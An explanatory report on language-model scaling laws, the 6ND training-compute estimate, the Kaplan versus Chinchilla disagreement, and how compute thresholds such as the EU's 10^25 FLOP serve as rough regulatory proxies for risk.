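# Revised scaling laws and training-compute thresholds in AI regulation

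## What is training compute, and how does a law use it?

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an artificial intelligence model. Researchers use fitted formulas called scaling laws to forecast from it how well a language model will predict text. Since 2023, governments have also used it to regulate models. If training took more than a fixed number of operations, extra duties apply, such as notifying an authority or testing for dangerous abilities. The best-known scaling laws date from 2020. A 2022 study revised them, and researchers have since disputed and refitted the revision. Better training methods keep lowering the number of operations needed for a given ability, but the thresholds written into statutes do not adjust to match.

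Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Each is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. Here, FLOP always means a count of operations, while the FLOP per second that chip makers quote is a speed. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law-journal article, likens compute to the distance a car has travelled. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an NVIDIA A100, a chip with a top speed of 312 trillion operations per second, which completes about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. At that rate, ten thousand A100s would need about a year to reach 10^26 FLOP, the higher of the two thresholds that matter most in current law.

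### Parameters, tokens and loss

A language model consists largely of adjustable numbers called parameters, which are arranged in layers. N stands for the number of parameters. Before training, the developer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) split 16.2 billion words of web text into 22.9 billion tokens, roughly 1.4 per word. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and training adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. D stands for the number of tokens the model processes in training, counting every pass if the developer uses the same text more than once.

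Loss is the model's average error at this task across all tokens. The error on each token is the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token, with the minus sign dropped, and is measured in nats. A model that gives 32,000 tokens equal probability has a loss of ln 32,000, or 10.373. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) lists this as the starting value for a vocabulary of that size. A loss of 2 means that the model typically gives the correct token a probability of about one in seven. Some researchers report the same information as perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss.

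Loss figures from different developers cannot be compared directly, because loss is averaged per token and developers split text into tokens differently. If a word carries 4 nats of surprise in total, the average is 2 nats per token when the word is split into two tokens and 1 nat when it is split into four. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which by itself gives its models a lower perplexity per token.

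### Six operations per parameter per token

Training compute, C, is approximately 6ND, where N is the number of parameters in the model and D is the number of tokens it is trained on. The 6 is the approximate number of arithmetic operations training requires per parameter for each token.

Inside a layer, the computer multiplies the incoming numbers by the layer's parameters and adds up the products. Each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition, so sending a token through a model with N parameters, the forward pass, takes about 2N operations. The backward pass starts from the loss and moves back layer by layer, making two calculations at each. The first is how the loss would change if the layer's parameters changed slightly, which gives the direction in which to adjust them. The second is how the loss would change if the layer's inputs changed. Those inputs are the outputs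 of the layer before, so this result is used to calculate that layer's corrections. Across the model, each calculation takes about as many operations as the forward pass, so the backward pass takes about 4N. The total is about 6N operations per token, or 6ND for a training run on D tokens.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in machine learning, examined the exceptions. The first layer has no layer before it, so it requires only half of the backward work, but this hardly matters in a deep network. The final adjustment of the parameters takes extra operations, but only once per batch of text. Adam, a common method of adjustment, requires about 18 operations per parameter. Kaplan and colleagues typically used batches of about 524,000 tokens, for which the two passes take about three million operations per parameter, so the adjustment is negligible.

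The table applies the formula to five models. The sizes of the first three come from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022). The last two are unnamed examples from the European Commission (2025), whose guidelines for providers of general-purpose models recommend the same formula.

| Model | Parameters (N) | Tokens (D) | 6ND |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.2 × 10^23 |
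| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 5.0 × 10^23 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10^23 |
| Commission's Model A | 3.8 billion | 3.3 trillion | 7.5 × 10^22 |
| Commission's Model C | 0.6 billion | 36 trillion | 1.3 × 10^23 |

A smaller model can take more compute to train than a larger one. Chinchilla has a quarter of Gopher's parameters but took slightly more operations by this count, and Model C took more than Model A with less than a sixth of the parameters. None of the five models comes near the legal thresholds. Chinchilla would need 17 times its compute to reach 10^25 operations.

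The formula is an approximation, and a poor one for some models. In a mixture-of-experts model, only a few of the blocks, or "experts", process each token, and Epoch AI advises counting only the active ones. The formula also leaves out the work of relating each token to earlier tokens in its context. Kaplan and colleagues thought this was safe as long as the model's width (how many numbers pass from layer to layer for each token) is well above one-twelfth of the context length. At a width of 8,000, the omitted work equals the counted work when the context reaches 96,000 tokens. The Commission repeats the one-twelfth rule but, apparently by mistake, compares the context length with the number of parameters instead of the width. A model with a billion parameters would meet that condition at any context shorter than 12 billion tokens, so the condition excludes practically nothing. A provider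 that trains on very long contexts could therefore follow the guidance and still undercount its compute.

Training compute can also be estimated from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their top speed and the share of that speed they achieved. For an image model that took 200,000 chip-hours on A100s, the Commission assumes a top speed of 300 trillion operations per second and 50% utilisation, and gets about 10^23 FLOP. It accepts either method if the provider believes the estimate is right to within 30%. Hoffmann and colleagues' own figure for Gopher, 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP, is about 14% above the 6ND value, which gives some idea of how much estimates can differ.

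### What a power law predicts

Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls as a power law of compute. If each model is the best size for its compute budget, loss is proportional to about C^−0.05, where C is compute. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.891, a fall of about 11%. Halving the loss takes 2^20, or about a million, times as much compute. The power law is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes, so researchers can fit it to small, cheap runs and extend it to large ones.

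No amount of compute can bring the loss to zero, since nobody can predict text perfectly. Kaplan and colleagues expected their line to flatten eventually but left that out of the formula. Hoffmann and colleagues put it in:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the floor, the loss that remains because the text itself is unpredictable. The second term is the loss added by having a finite number of parameters, and the third is the loss added by finite training. Both shrink as power laws. The researchers fit the constants A, B, α and β to their experiments. The percentages apply only to the part of the loss above the floor. If the floor is 1.7, the loss is 2.2, and the part above the floor falls as C^−0.05, then ten times the compute cuts that part from 0.50 to about 0.45, and the total loss drops by only 2.5%. Whether that reduction matters depends on what the model can do at a loss of 2.15 that it could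 not do at 2.2, which the formula does not predict.

### Pretraining, post-training and inference

Everything so far concerns pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Post-training then turns this text predictor into an assistant that writes code and solves problems. The developer trains the model further on chosen examples or uses reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Inference is the use of the finished model.

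Inference needs only the forward pass, about 2N operations per token. A model's total inference compute therefore matches its training compute once it has processed three times as many tokens as it was trained on, which for Chinchilla would be 4.2 trillion. A single request uses very little compute by comparison, but *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* notes that total inference compute for widely used systems can exceed training compute by several orders of magnitude.

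Post-training is hard to account for in a single compute figure. Heim and Koessler reported in 2024 that fine-tuning usually took about 1% of pretraining compute, and at most about 14% apart from one small robotics model. But they also cited estimates that post-training improvements can raise capability as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. They recommended counting only pretraining, partly because scaling laws are based on pretraining runs, whereas the EU counts post-training as well.

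### From a count of operations to a judgement of risk

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a law applies duties or closer scrutiny to a model. The EU AI Act sets one at 10^25 FLOP. The other main threshold, 10^26, first appeared in US Executive Order 14110, which President Trump has since revoked, and California's SB 53 also uses it. Anthropic called that figure a starting point for regulation when it backed the California bill, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. Heim and Koessler estimate that the compute for a final training run costs about $7 million at 10^25 FLOP and $70 million at 10^26, at a rental price they call optimistic. With an exponent of −0.05, a model trained with 10^26 FLOP has a loss, measured above the floor, about 11% lower than a model trained with 10^25.

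Lawmakers care about harm, and the count of operations stands in for it by way of three assumptions: that compute predicts loss, that loss predicts capability, and that capability predicts risk. Heim and Koessler set out this chain and call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk because none of the three correlations is perfect. The errors also compound. If each link had a correlation of 0.8, and nothing else connected the two ends, compute and risk would correlate at only about 0.5. (The 0.8 is an illustration; nobody has measured all three.)

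Scaling laws cover only the first link, and each law covers only one training method. A law's constants change with the training data. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) fits Hoffmann and colleagues' formula to two collections of web text, one more heavily filtered than the other. The floor is 1.84 for the less filtered text and 1.69 for the more filtered text. The values of α are 0.30 and 0.36, respectively, so doubling the parameters shrinks the size penalty by 19% and 22%. A law fitted to last year's method therefore cannot give the loss that the same compute will produce with next year's.

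Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined 13 OpenAI models and found that loss (the logarithm of perplexity) has been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Loss over calendar time reflects both larger training runs and better methods, so a scaling law based on compute alone could not have predicted this acceleration.

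The second link is looser. On some tasks, larger models do worse, at least for a while. On others, ability seems to appear suddenly. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* reports that early models in GPT-3's development scored close to zero on arithmetic, until scores jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Critics reply that such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, and that a measure with partial credit would show steady progress. They may be right about the cause, but the all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters to a regulator, because an attacker's code, for example, either works or does not.

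Developers still put a good deal of weight on loss. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes it as a shared measure across companies. Jared Kaplan, who worked on the 2020 study and is now chief science officer at Anthropic, calls it an excellent research tool for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining. But his *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) also stresses that pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows, so two models with the same loss can end up with quite different abilities.

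Scaling research does not address the third link, from capability to risk. Heim and Koessler note that risk also depends on how many people want to misuse a model and how skilled they are, whether the model helps attackers more than defenders, and how well institutions cope with failures. All of these can change while the model and its training compute stay the same.

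## What did the 2020 and 2022 scaling laws recommend?

A compute budget fixes only the product of a model's size and the amount of its training data. Under C = 6ND, a developer with 10^23 FLOP can train 10 billion parameters on 1.7 trillion tokens, or 100 billion parameters on 170 billion tokens. The two models will have different losses, and the larger will cost ten times as much to run. Researchers call the split with the lowest loss compute-optimal. In 2020, a group working mostly at OpenAI recommended putting most of any extra compute into a larger model. In 2022, a group at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, recommended dividing extra compute equally between size and data.

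### The 2020 advice: mostly a bigger model

Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers, the network design behind most large language models, ranging in size from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion. These counts exclude the embedding parameters, which turn each token into a list of numbers, because the trends were clearer without them. The datasets ranged from 22 million to 23 billion tokens. A standard run made 250,000 updates and processed about 131 billion tokens, or roughly six passes through the full collection of web text. The models' shape had little effect on the loss. A model with six very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of a similarly sized model with 48 narrower ones, so the researchers could describe a model by its parameter count, N, alone.

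They then measured how loss falls when one resource is scarce and the others are plentiful:

- Limited parameters: L = (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076
- Limited data: L = (5.4 × 10^13 / D)^0.095
- Limited compute, at the best model size: L = (3.1 × 10^8 / C)^0.050, with C in units of 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP (a day's work at 10^15 operations per second)

Doubling the parameters cuts the loss by about 5%, doubling the data by about 6%, and doubling the compute by about 3%. The large constants depend on how the developer splits text into tokens and have no fundamental meaning.

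Kaplan and colleagues recommended using a fixed compute budget to train a very large model and stopping well before its loss levels off, at about 10% above its eventual level. They favoured size, even though data has the larger exponent, because they found that larger models reach a given loss after fewer tokens. Compared with training a smaller model to within 2% of its own final loss, stopping early reaches the same loss with 2.7 times the parameters but only about an eighth of the updates, and uses 65% less compute.

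"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) found that the optimal model size grows as C^0.73, where C is training compute, and the amount of data as C^0.27. It suggested that "big models may be more important than big data." With ten times the compute, the model should be about five times larger and trained on about twice the data. A millionfold increase would make the model 24,000 times larger and the dataset only 42 times larger.

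"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) lists several weaknesses in its own results. It had no theory to explain the laws, so it could not establish when they were reliable. Its experiments did not test higher learning rates (larger adjustments at each update) in the short runs that its advice favoured. Its laws also contradicted one another at large scale. On the recommended path, data grows roughly as C^0.27, where C is training compute, but by the paper's own estimate it would have to grow as C^0.54 to keep the model from overfitting (fitting quirks of its training text). With enough compute, the compute law therefore predicts a lower loss than the data law allows. The paper puts the crossing near 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP, a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, and says it could be ten times higher or lower. The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP is about 12 times the central estimate.

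Developers did build bigger models and left the data roughly where it was. Gopher has 60% more parameters than GPT-3 but got the same number of tokens. Megatron-Turing NLG, from Microsoft and NVIDIA, has 530 billion parameters and got only 270 billion tokens. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, puts GPT-3 and Gopher at one to two tokens per parameter. Even Gopher was more cautious than the 2020 fit. For its compute, Kaplan and colleagues' constants give about 440 billion parameters and 190 billion tokens. (Those constants refer to an ideal minimum of compute, which they put at half of what an efficiently run job uses. The figures here allow for that.)

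### The 2022 advice: size and data in equal measure

Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, from 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. Most had over 500 million parameters, whereas many of the 2020 models had under 100 million. They also matched the learning-rate schedule, which reduces the size of the model's updates as training proceeds, to the length of each run. They attributed part of their disagreement with the 2020 study to its fixed schedule. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attributed most of it to the 2020 study's exclusion of embedding parameters and its use of small models. Hoffmann and colleagues used three methods to estimate the best split of compute between model size and training data.

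The most direct method was to read the best combination of model size and training data off the training curves. The researchers took models of up to 10 billion parameters and trained each size for four different lengths, the longest 16 times the shortest. Each run produced a curve of loss against compute. At each of 1,500 levels of compute, they picked the run with the lowest loss, whose size and token count were the best combination found for that amount of compute. They then fitted power laws to these results and found that size and data each grew as C^0.50, where C is compute.

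For the method they called IsoFLOP profiles, they chose nine compute budgets between 6 × 10^18 and 3 × 10^21 FLOP. At each budget they trained models of many sizes, giving larger models fewer tokens so that every run used the same compute. Final loss plotted against model size forms a U-shaped curve, because the smallest models can't make full use of their training text and the largest see too little text for their size. They fitted a parabola to each curve to find its minimum, and a power law through the nine minima gave exponents of 0.49 for size and 0.51 for data. Repeating the method on another collection of web text and on computer code gave size exponents of 0.50 and 0.53, respectively. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes this as arguably the most widely adopted of the three methods, with Meta, DeepSeek and Microsoft among its users, although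 the curves are not true parabolas and the fit can miss the minimum.

Finally, they fitted their loss formula, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, to the final losses of all these runs at once. The fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, which implies exponents of 0.46 for size and 0.54 for data. In *Chinchilla scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) consider the formula the most useful of the three results because it gives a loss for any combination of size and data, not just the best one. However, they also found that the published constants fit the experiments poorly.

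The table compares the results and shows how much compute and data would make Gopher's size, 280 billion parameters, the best choice under each. The compute and token figures in the last row follow from Kaplan and colleagues' constants.

| Method | Size grows as | Data grows as | Compute for 280 billion parameters | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training curves | C^0.50 | C^0.50 | 9.9 × 10^24 | 5.9 trillion |
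| IsoFLOP profiles | C^0.49 | C^0.51 | 1.2 × 10^25 | 7.1 trillion |
| Fitted formula | C^0.46 | C^0.54 | 3.5 × 10^25 | 20.1 trillion |
| Kaplan and colleagues | C^0.73 | C^0.27 | 2.7 × 10^23 | 0.16 trillion |

With exponents of one half, a tenfold increase in compute calls for a model about 3.2 times larger, trained on 3.2 times as much data. The three 2022 estimates have nearly identical exponents, but the optimal compute they give for a 280-billion-parameter model differs by a factor of 3.5, because small differences in the exponent add up over a long extrapolation. Even the closest of the three is 37 times higher than the 2020 figure.

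### Deriving the optimal split

The exponents in the third row of the table follow from the loss formula with a little calculus. Since C = 6ND, the number of tokens is D = C/6N. Substituting this leaves the loss as a function of size alone:

L = E + A/N^α + B(6N/C)^β

As N grows, the second term shrinks, because a larger model can capture more, and the third grows, because there are fewer tokens to train it on. The loss is lowest where the two changes cancel, so the derivative with respect to N is zero:

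−αA/N^(α+1) + βB(6/C)^β N^(β−1) = 0

Multiplying by N and putting D back in gives the condition for the best split:

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

The left side is how much the loss falls for each proportional increase in parameters, and the right side is the same for tokens. A 1% increase in either costs 1% more compute. If the two sides differ, the developer can lower the loss at no extra cost by moving compute to the side that gives more. Solving for N and D:

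N = G(C/6)^(β/(α+β))

D = (1/G)(C/6)^(α/(α+β))

where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)).

The two exponents always add up to 1. If α and β are equal, both exponents are one half, and model size and data grow at the same rate. In the published fit, α is a little larger than β, so the penalty for a small model fades faster than the penalty for limited data, and slightly more of any new compute should go into data.

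By the same algebra, the loss above the floor falls along the optimal path as C^(−αβ/(α+β)), or about C^−0.15 with these constants, so using ten times the compute cuts it by roughly 30%. Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of 0.05 is smaller partly because it describes the whole loss, including the floor.

Gopher fails the condition by a wide margin. With the constants to four digits, as Pearce and Song list them, its limited size adds 0.053 to the loss and its limited data adds 0.221. Multiplying these by α and β gives 0.018 and 0.063, so 1% more tokens would have helped about 3.5 times as much as 1% more parameters. Enlarging the model without adding data would have gained little. The formula gives Gopher a loss of 1.97, and even an infinitely large model trained on the same 300 billion tokens would have a loss of 1.91.

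### Chinchilla against Gopher

For Gopher's compute, the formula gives an optimal size of 40 billion parameters, and the training curves give 67 billion. Hoffmann and colleagues tested the upper end of that range by training Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on nearly five times as many tokens as Gopher. Chinchilla has 80 layers, like Gopher, but they are half as wide.

| Test | Chinchilla | Gopher |
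|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 67.6% | 60.0% |
| BIG-bench (62 varied tasks) | 65.1% | 54.4% |
| RACE-h (reading comprehension) | 82.3% | 71.6% |
| Natural Questions (facts from memory, five examples shown) | 31.5% | 24.5% |
| TruthfulQA (questions that invite false answers, no examples shown) | 43.6% | 29.5% |
| LAMBADA (the last word of a passage) | 77.4% | 74.5% |
| HellaSwag (everyday common sense) | 80.8% | 79.2% |
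| PIQA (physical common sense) | 81.8% | 81.8% |

The gains are large on tests of knowledge and reading and small on tests of common sense. Of the 57 MMLU subjects, Chinchilla did better on 51 and worse on four: college mathematics, econometrics, formal logic and moral scenarios. Its MMLU average, published in March 2022, already exceeded the 63.4% that a group of 73 forecasters had expected the best model to reach by June 2023.

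On WikiText-103, a set of Wikipedia articles, Chinchilla's perplexity was 7.16 and Gopher's was 7.75, a difference in loss of only 0.08 nats. Hoffmann and colleagues put less weight on this kind of result, because a model trained on more text is more likely to have been trained on the test passages. The two models produced text of similar toxicity. An automatic classifier scored 25,000 unprompted passages from each, and the average toxicity score was 0.087 for Chinchilla and 0.081 for Gopher.

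Besides changing the split, Chinchilla's developers used a newer method for adjusting the parameters, kept a more precise copy of them during training, modified the tokenizer and altered the mix of text. In their test on a model of 680 million parameters, the first two of these changes lowered the loss with the split unchanged, so some of Chinchilla's lead probably comes from them.

A smaller experiment gives a cleaner comparison. At 10^21 FLOP, Kaplan and colleagues' fit gives an optimal size of 4.68 billion parameters, and the 2022 training curves give 2.86 billion. Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model close to each size, with the same batch size, learning rate and proportions, and the smaller one finished with the lower loss. The two comparisons are good evidence that the models of the time were too big for their compute. They don't determine the exact exponents, and Hoffmann and colleagues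 pointed out that they had only two comparable runs at large scale and none at intermediate scales.

### The optimal split at the EU threshold

Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, and that ratio became the rule of thumb. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) found that the Chinchilla study's parameter counts were ambiguous by up to 15%, but that the best ratio stays near 20 under any of three interpretations. This ratio is best only for a developer who wants the lowest training loss from a fixed training budget, as *Agentic Large Language Models* stresses.

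With D = 20N, training compute is C = 6N × 20N = 120N². At the EU's threshold:

N = √(10^25 / 120) ≈ 2.9 × 10^11

That is about 290 billion parameters trained on 5.8 trillion tokens. The training-curve estimate is almost the same, with 280 billion parameters at 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP. At 10^26 FLOP, the parameter and token counts both grow by a factor of √10, to about 910 billion parameters and 18 trillion tokens.

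At 10^25 FLOP, the fitted formula gives a noticeably different answer, about 150 billion parameters and 11 trillion tokens, but the losses it predicts for the two designs differ by just 0.003. Loss changes very little near the optimum, so missing it by a factor of two makes little difference. This is also one reason researchers find the exact optimum hard to locate. Kaplan and colleagues had found the same pattern in their own fits. A model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the optimal size needs at most about 20% more compute to reach the same loss.

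For 10^25 FLOP, the 2020 scaling laws would recommend about 3.9 trillion parameters and 430 billion tokens, a split well outside that range. The 2022 formula predicts a loss of 1.91 for such a model and 1.92 for Chinchilla, which used a seventeenth of the compute.

All of these figures are extrapolations. The largest IsoFLOP budget was 3 × 10^21 FLOP, and the EU threshold is more than 3,000 times larger. Hoffmann and colleagues also saw the optimal model size start to fall below a straight power law at their highest budgets, so they may still have overestimated it. Their runs used less text than they had collected, so the results do not cover developers who must repeat their data.

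### Why a limit on parameters would have failed

In early 2022, parameter count was the usual shorthand for how advanced a language model was. Suppose a legislature had used it to place duties on every model with more than 100 billion parameters. The law would have covered GPT-3, which scores 43.9% on MMLU, along with Gopher and Megatron-Turing NLG, but not Chinchilla, which was better than all three. DeepMind would have avoided the duties without trying to, because the smaller model was the better use of its training budget. Chinchilla also needed less memory and about a quarter of Gopher's compute per token, so it could have spread more easily.

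A limit on training compute would have remained effective. A limit of 4 × 10^23 FLOP, for example, would have covered both Gopher and Chinchilla but not GPT-3. Because 6ND multiplies model size by the amount of training data, a developer cannot get under such a limit merely by trading one for the other.

More compute could also make up for a poor split between parameters and training tokens. Google's PaLM, released soon after Chinchilla, has 540 billion parameters but was trained on only 768 billion tokens. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) reported in a summary of their work, *An empirical analysis of compute-optimal large language model training*, that PaLM used about five times Chinchilla's compute and, as their methods predicted, outperformed it on a range of tasks. They estimated that the best use of PaLM's compute would have been to train a model with 140 billion parameters on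 3 trillion tokens.

Models trained with more compute did not always perform better, though. By the 6ND formula, Megatron-Turing NLG took 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP, nearly 50% more than Chinchilla, but it did worse on four of the five tests for which Hoffmann and colleagues report comparable scores. A threshold of 7 × 10^23 FLOP would have covered Megatron-Turing NLG but not Chinchilla, the stronger model.

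The more lasting difficulty is that the same amount of compute came to produce more capable models. Gopher, trained with about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, scored 60% on MMLU at the end of 2021. A few months later, Chinchilla scored 67.6% with only slightly more compute, mainly because its developers had divided the budget better between model size and training data. A legislator who had judged Gopher just short of worrying and set the limit a little above Chinchilla's compute would have exempted a considerably more capable model.

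## Why did the two studies disagree?

Kaplan et al. (2020) found that the best model size grows with compute to the power of 0.73, while Hoffmann et al. (2022) found a power of 0.50, even though both trained the same kind of network on the same task. Two papers from 2024 traced most of the gap to how Kaplan et al. counted parameters and compute, and to training settings that hurt the performance of their smallest models.

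### The learning-rate explanation

Developers usually lower the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, along a cosine curve that approaches zero at the planned end of the run. Kaplan and colleagues planned nearly all their runs for about 131 billion tokens and used the losses partway through as the results of shorter runs. The learning rate was still high at those points, so the losses were higher than they would have been on a schedule that ended there.

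Hoffmann and colleagues argued that this made training on less data look less effective than it is and contributed to the advice to favour size. They showed that the final loss was clearly worse when the planned schedule was more than 25% longer than the run. But they did not show that a mismatched schedule changes the best split between size and data, and both 2024 papers found that it hardly does. Their other suggestion, that the 2020 models were too small to extrapolate from, has held up better.

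### Correcting the 2020 experiment one step at a time

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, recreated the 2020 experiment and then corrected its suspected faults one by one. They trained models of 16 sizes, from 5 million to 901 million parameters, on two collections of web text, in over 900 runs. At each of 12 compute budgets, from 1.25 × 10^16 to 2.56 × 10^19 FLOP, they found the model size with the lowest loss. They then fitted a power law to those sizes. Its exponent measures how fast the best size grows with compute.

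Their target was 0.88 because the 2020 runs gave that figure directly, whereas the well-known 0.73 was adjusted afterwards. Kaplan and colleagues knew that their batches (the text processed between updates) were inefficiently large for some runs, so they estimated how much compute smaller batches would have needed and refitted the law.

| Setup | Exponent, OpenWebText2 | Exponent, RefinedWeb | Best tokens per parameter, RefinedWeb |
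|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 setup, reproduced | 0.864 | 0.835 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Last layer counted | 0.699 | 0.706 | 9 to 232 |
| Warmup shortened as well | 0.603 | 0.602 | 7 to 50 |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run as well | 0.574 | 0.571 | 10 to 39 |
| Optimizer tuned for each size, without decay | 0.518 | 0.497 | 14 to 16 |

Kaplan and colleagues left the large tables at both ends of a language model out of their totals. The embedding table at the input takes almost no arithmetic, because the computer only looks up a row for each token. The last layer, or head, takes a full matrix multiplication to turn the final list of numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The Kaplan paper lists this compute but does not add it to the total. Porian and colleagues suggest that both tables may have been left out because Kaplan's models used the same parameters for both.

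Leaving out the last layer matters most for small models, because it holds most of their parameters. The smallest model in the reproduction has 5.17 million parameters, of which 4.84 million are in the last layer, so the 2020 method undercounts its size and compute by 93.5%. For the largest model the undercount is 8.4%. At a given nominal compute budget, the smallest model is therefore trained on nearly 16 times as many tokens as it should be, and the largest on only 9% more. This makes tiny models look better than they should at low budgets, which pulls down the lower end of the fitted line and makes it steeper. Counting the last layer lowered the exponent to about 0.70.

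Training usually starts with a warmup, in which the learning rate rises from a very low value, because large early steps can make training unstable. Kaplan and colleagues used a warmup of 3,000 updates, or 1.57 billion tokens, for every model. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model with fewer than about 79 million parameters should have finished training before that warmup ended. Small models therefore had to train for longer than was efficient to complete it. Once budgets were large enough for models to complete warmup, the best number of tokens grew slowly, and most of the extra compute seemed to belong in model size. Porian and colleagues instead gave each model one token of warmup per parameter, which brought the exponent to about 0.60. When they checked this on a model of 108 million parameters, the loss was within 0.004 nats of the loss with the best warmup length they tried.

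**Learning-rate decay.** Next they tested the 2022 explanation by training separate models for each budget, with the learning rate falling to 1% of its peak at the end of each run. This doubled the cost of the experiment and moved the exponent only from 0.60 to 0.57. The original schedule had barely begun to fall in the runs that mattered. None of the best runs used more than 10 billion tokens, and by that point a cosine planned for 131 billion has lowered the learning rate by less than 1.5%. Decay did reduce the loss substantially, including at the larger budgets, so developers have good reason to use it. It just doesn't explain the disagreement. (Porian and colleagues take "schedule" in the 2022 paper to mean decay, since that is what its experiment varied. If the word was meant to include warmup, Hoffmann and colleagues were partly right.)

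**Tuning.** The 2020 batch of 524,288 tokens is also too large for small models. At 20 tokens per parameter, the smallest model in the reproduction would receive only about 200 updates. Porian and colleagues ran 642 trials on models of up to 221 million parameters to find how the best batch size and learning rate change with model size. For the smallest model, they used a batch about one-thirteenth the 2020 size. Small batches give noisier information, so they also had to adjust β2, which controls how much past information the optimizer averages when it scales each update. With these settings and a constant learning rate, the exponent was 0.497 on RefinedWeb and 0.518 on OpenWebText2. The predicted best model size for Chinchilla's compute was within 15% of Chinchilla's actual size.

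On RefinedWeb, the three effective corrections lowered the exponent by 0.13, 0.10 and 0.11, though these amounts might differ if the corrections were made in another order. They don't all apply to the published 0.73, since Kaplan and colleagues had already adjusted for batch size. Porian and colleagues checked this by keeping their tuned settings but restoring the long warmup and again leaving the last layer out of the compute count. The exponent rose back to 0.717, which suggests that the 2020 adjustment for batch size worked and that the other two faults remained.

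The tuning trials used 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio that the 2022 study recommends, which might have favoured that ratio. Porian and colleagues estimated that perfect tuning at every ratio would shift the exponent by less than 0.032, away from the 2020 value. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, a survey of scaling-law papers, object that each fit rests on only 16 training runs and on losses interpolated between checkpoints. Their objection applies to the fits with a fixed schedule. The decay experiment used separate runs for each budget and gave nearly the same exponent as the step before it, so I don't expect more runs to overturn the result.

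### The same error derived from the formula

Pearce and Song reached a similar conclusion while training almost no models. They assumed that the 2022 loss formula was exactly true, then worked out what Kaplan and colleagues would have found by measuring it as they did in 2020, on small models and without counting the embedding parameters.

They first needed to relate the two ways of counting. The number of embedding parameters is the vocabulary size times the model's width. If models keep the same proportions as they grow, width rises as the cube root of size. Fitting this to the models in the 2022 study gave

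N_total = N + 47,491 × N^(1/3)

where N leaves out the embedding parameters. At N = 1,000, the embedding makes up 99.8% of the model. At about 10 million it makes up half, and at 1.58 billion only 3%.

They put this expression into the loss formula and generated artificial training curves for 20 models, ranging from 790 non-embedding parameters to 1.58 billion, to match the 2020 range. Then they picked the best model at each level of compute and fitted a power law. The exponent was 0.74 with the constants Hoffmann and colleagues published and 0.78 with Epoch AI's refitted constants. For total parameters, the exponents are 0.46 and 0.51 respectively.

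The steeper slope comes from the effect of embeddings on parameter counts in small models. Under the 2022 formula, the best model size grows with compute C as C^(β/(α+β)). In a tiny model nearly all the parameters are embeddings, so the total grows only as the cube root of N, the number of non-embedding parameters, and the size penalty shrinks as N^(−α/3) instead of N^(−α). Replacing α with α/3 gives an exponent of 0.76 with the refitted constants. In very large models the embeddings are negligible and the exponent returns to 0.51. Between these extremes the relationship bends, so no single power law describes it, and one fitted to small models will be too steep for larger ones.

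Pearce and Song then trained five real models, each with 0.8 to 4.6 million total parameters. The exponent was 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings. Changing the learning-rate schedule made much less difference. Moving from the 2020 type of schedule to the 2022 type raised the exponent from 0.46 to 0.49, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues' explanation predicts a decrease. Using one untuned learning rate for every model raised it to 0.58.

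The same approach accounts for most of a second disagreement, over how fast loss falls with compute. Before the adjustment for batch size, the 2020 exponent was 0.057. The 2022 formula implies 0.155, or 0.178 with the refitted constants. Part of the difference is that the 2020 law has no floor. If the loss is 3 nats and the floor is 1.82, more compute can remove at most 1.18 nats, and an exponent of 0.178 on that portion looks like an exponent of 0.07 on the total loss. When Pearce and Song fitted the 2020 form to their artificial curves, leaving out the floor and embedding compute, they got 0.066 and 0.069.

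### How far the two accounts agree

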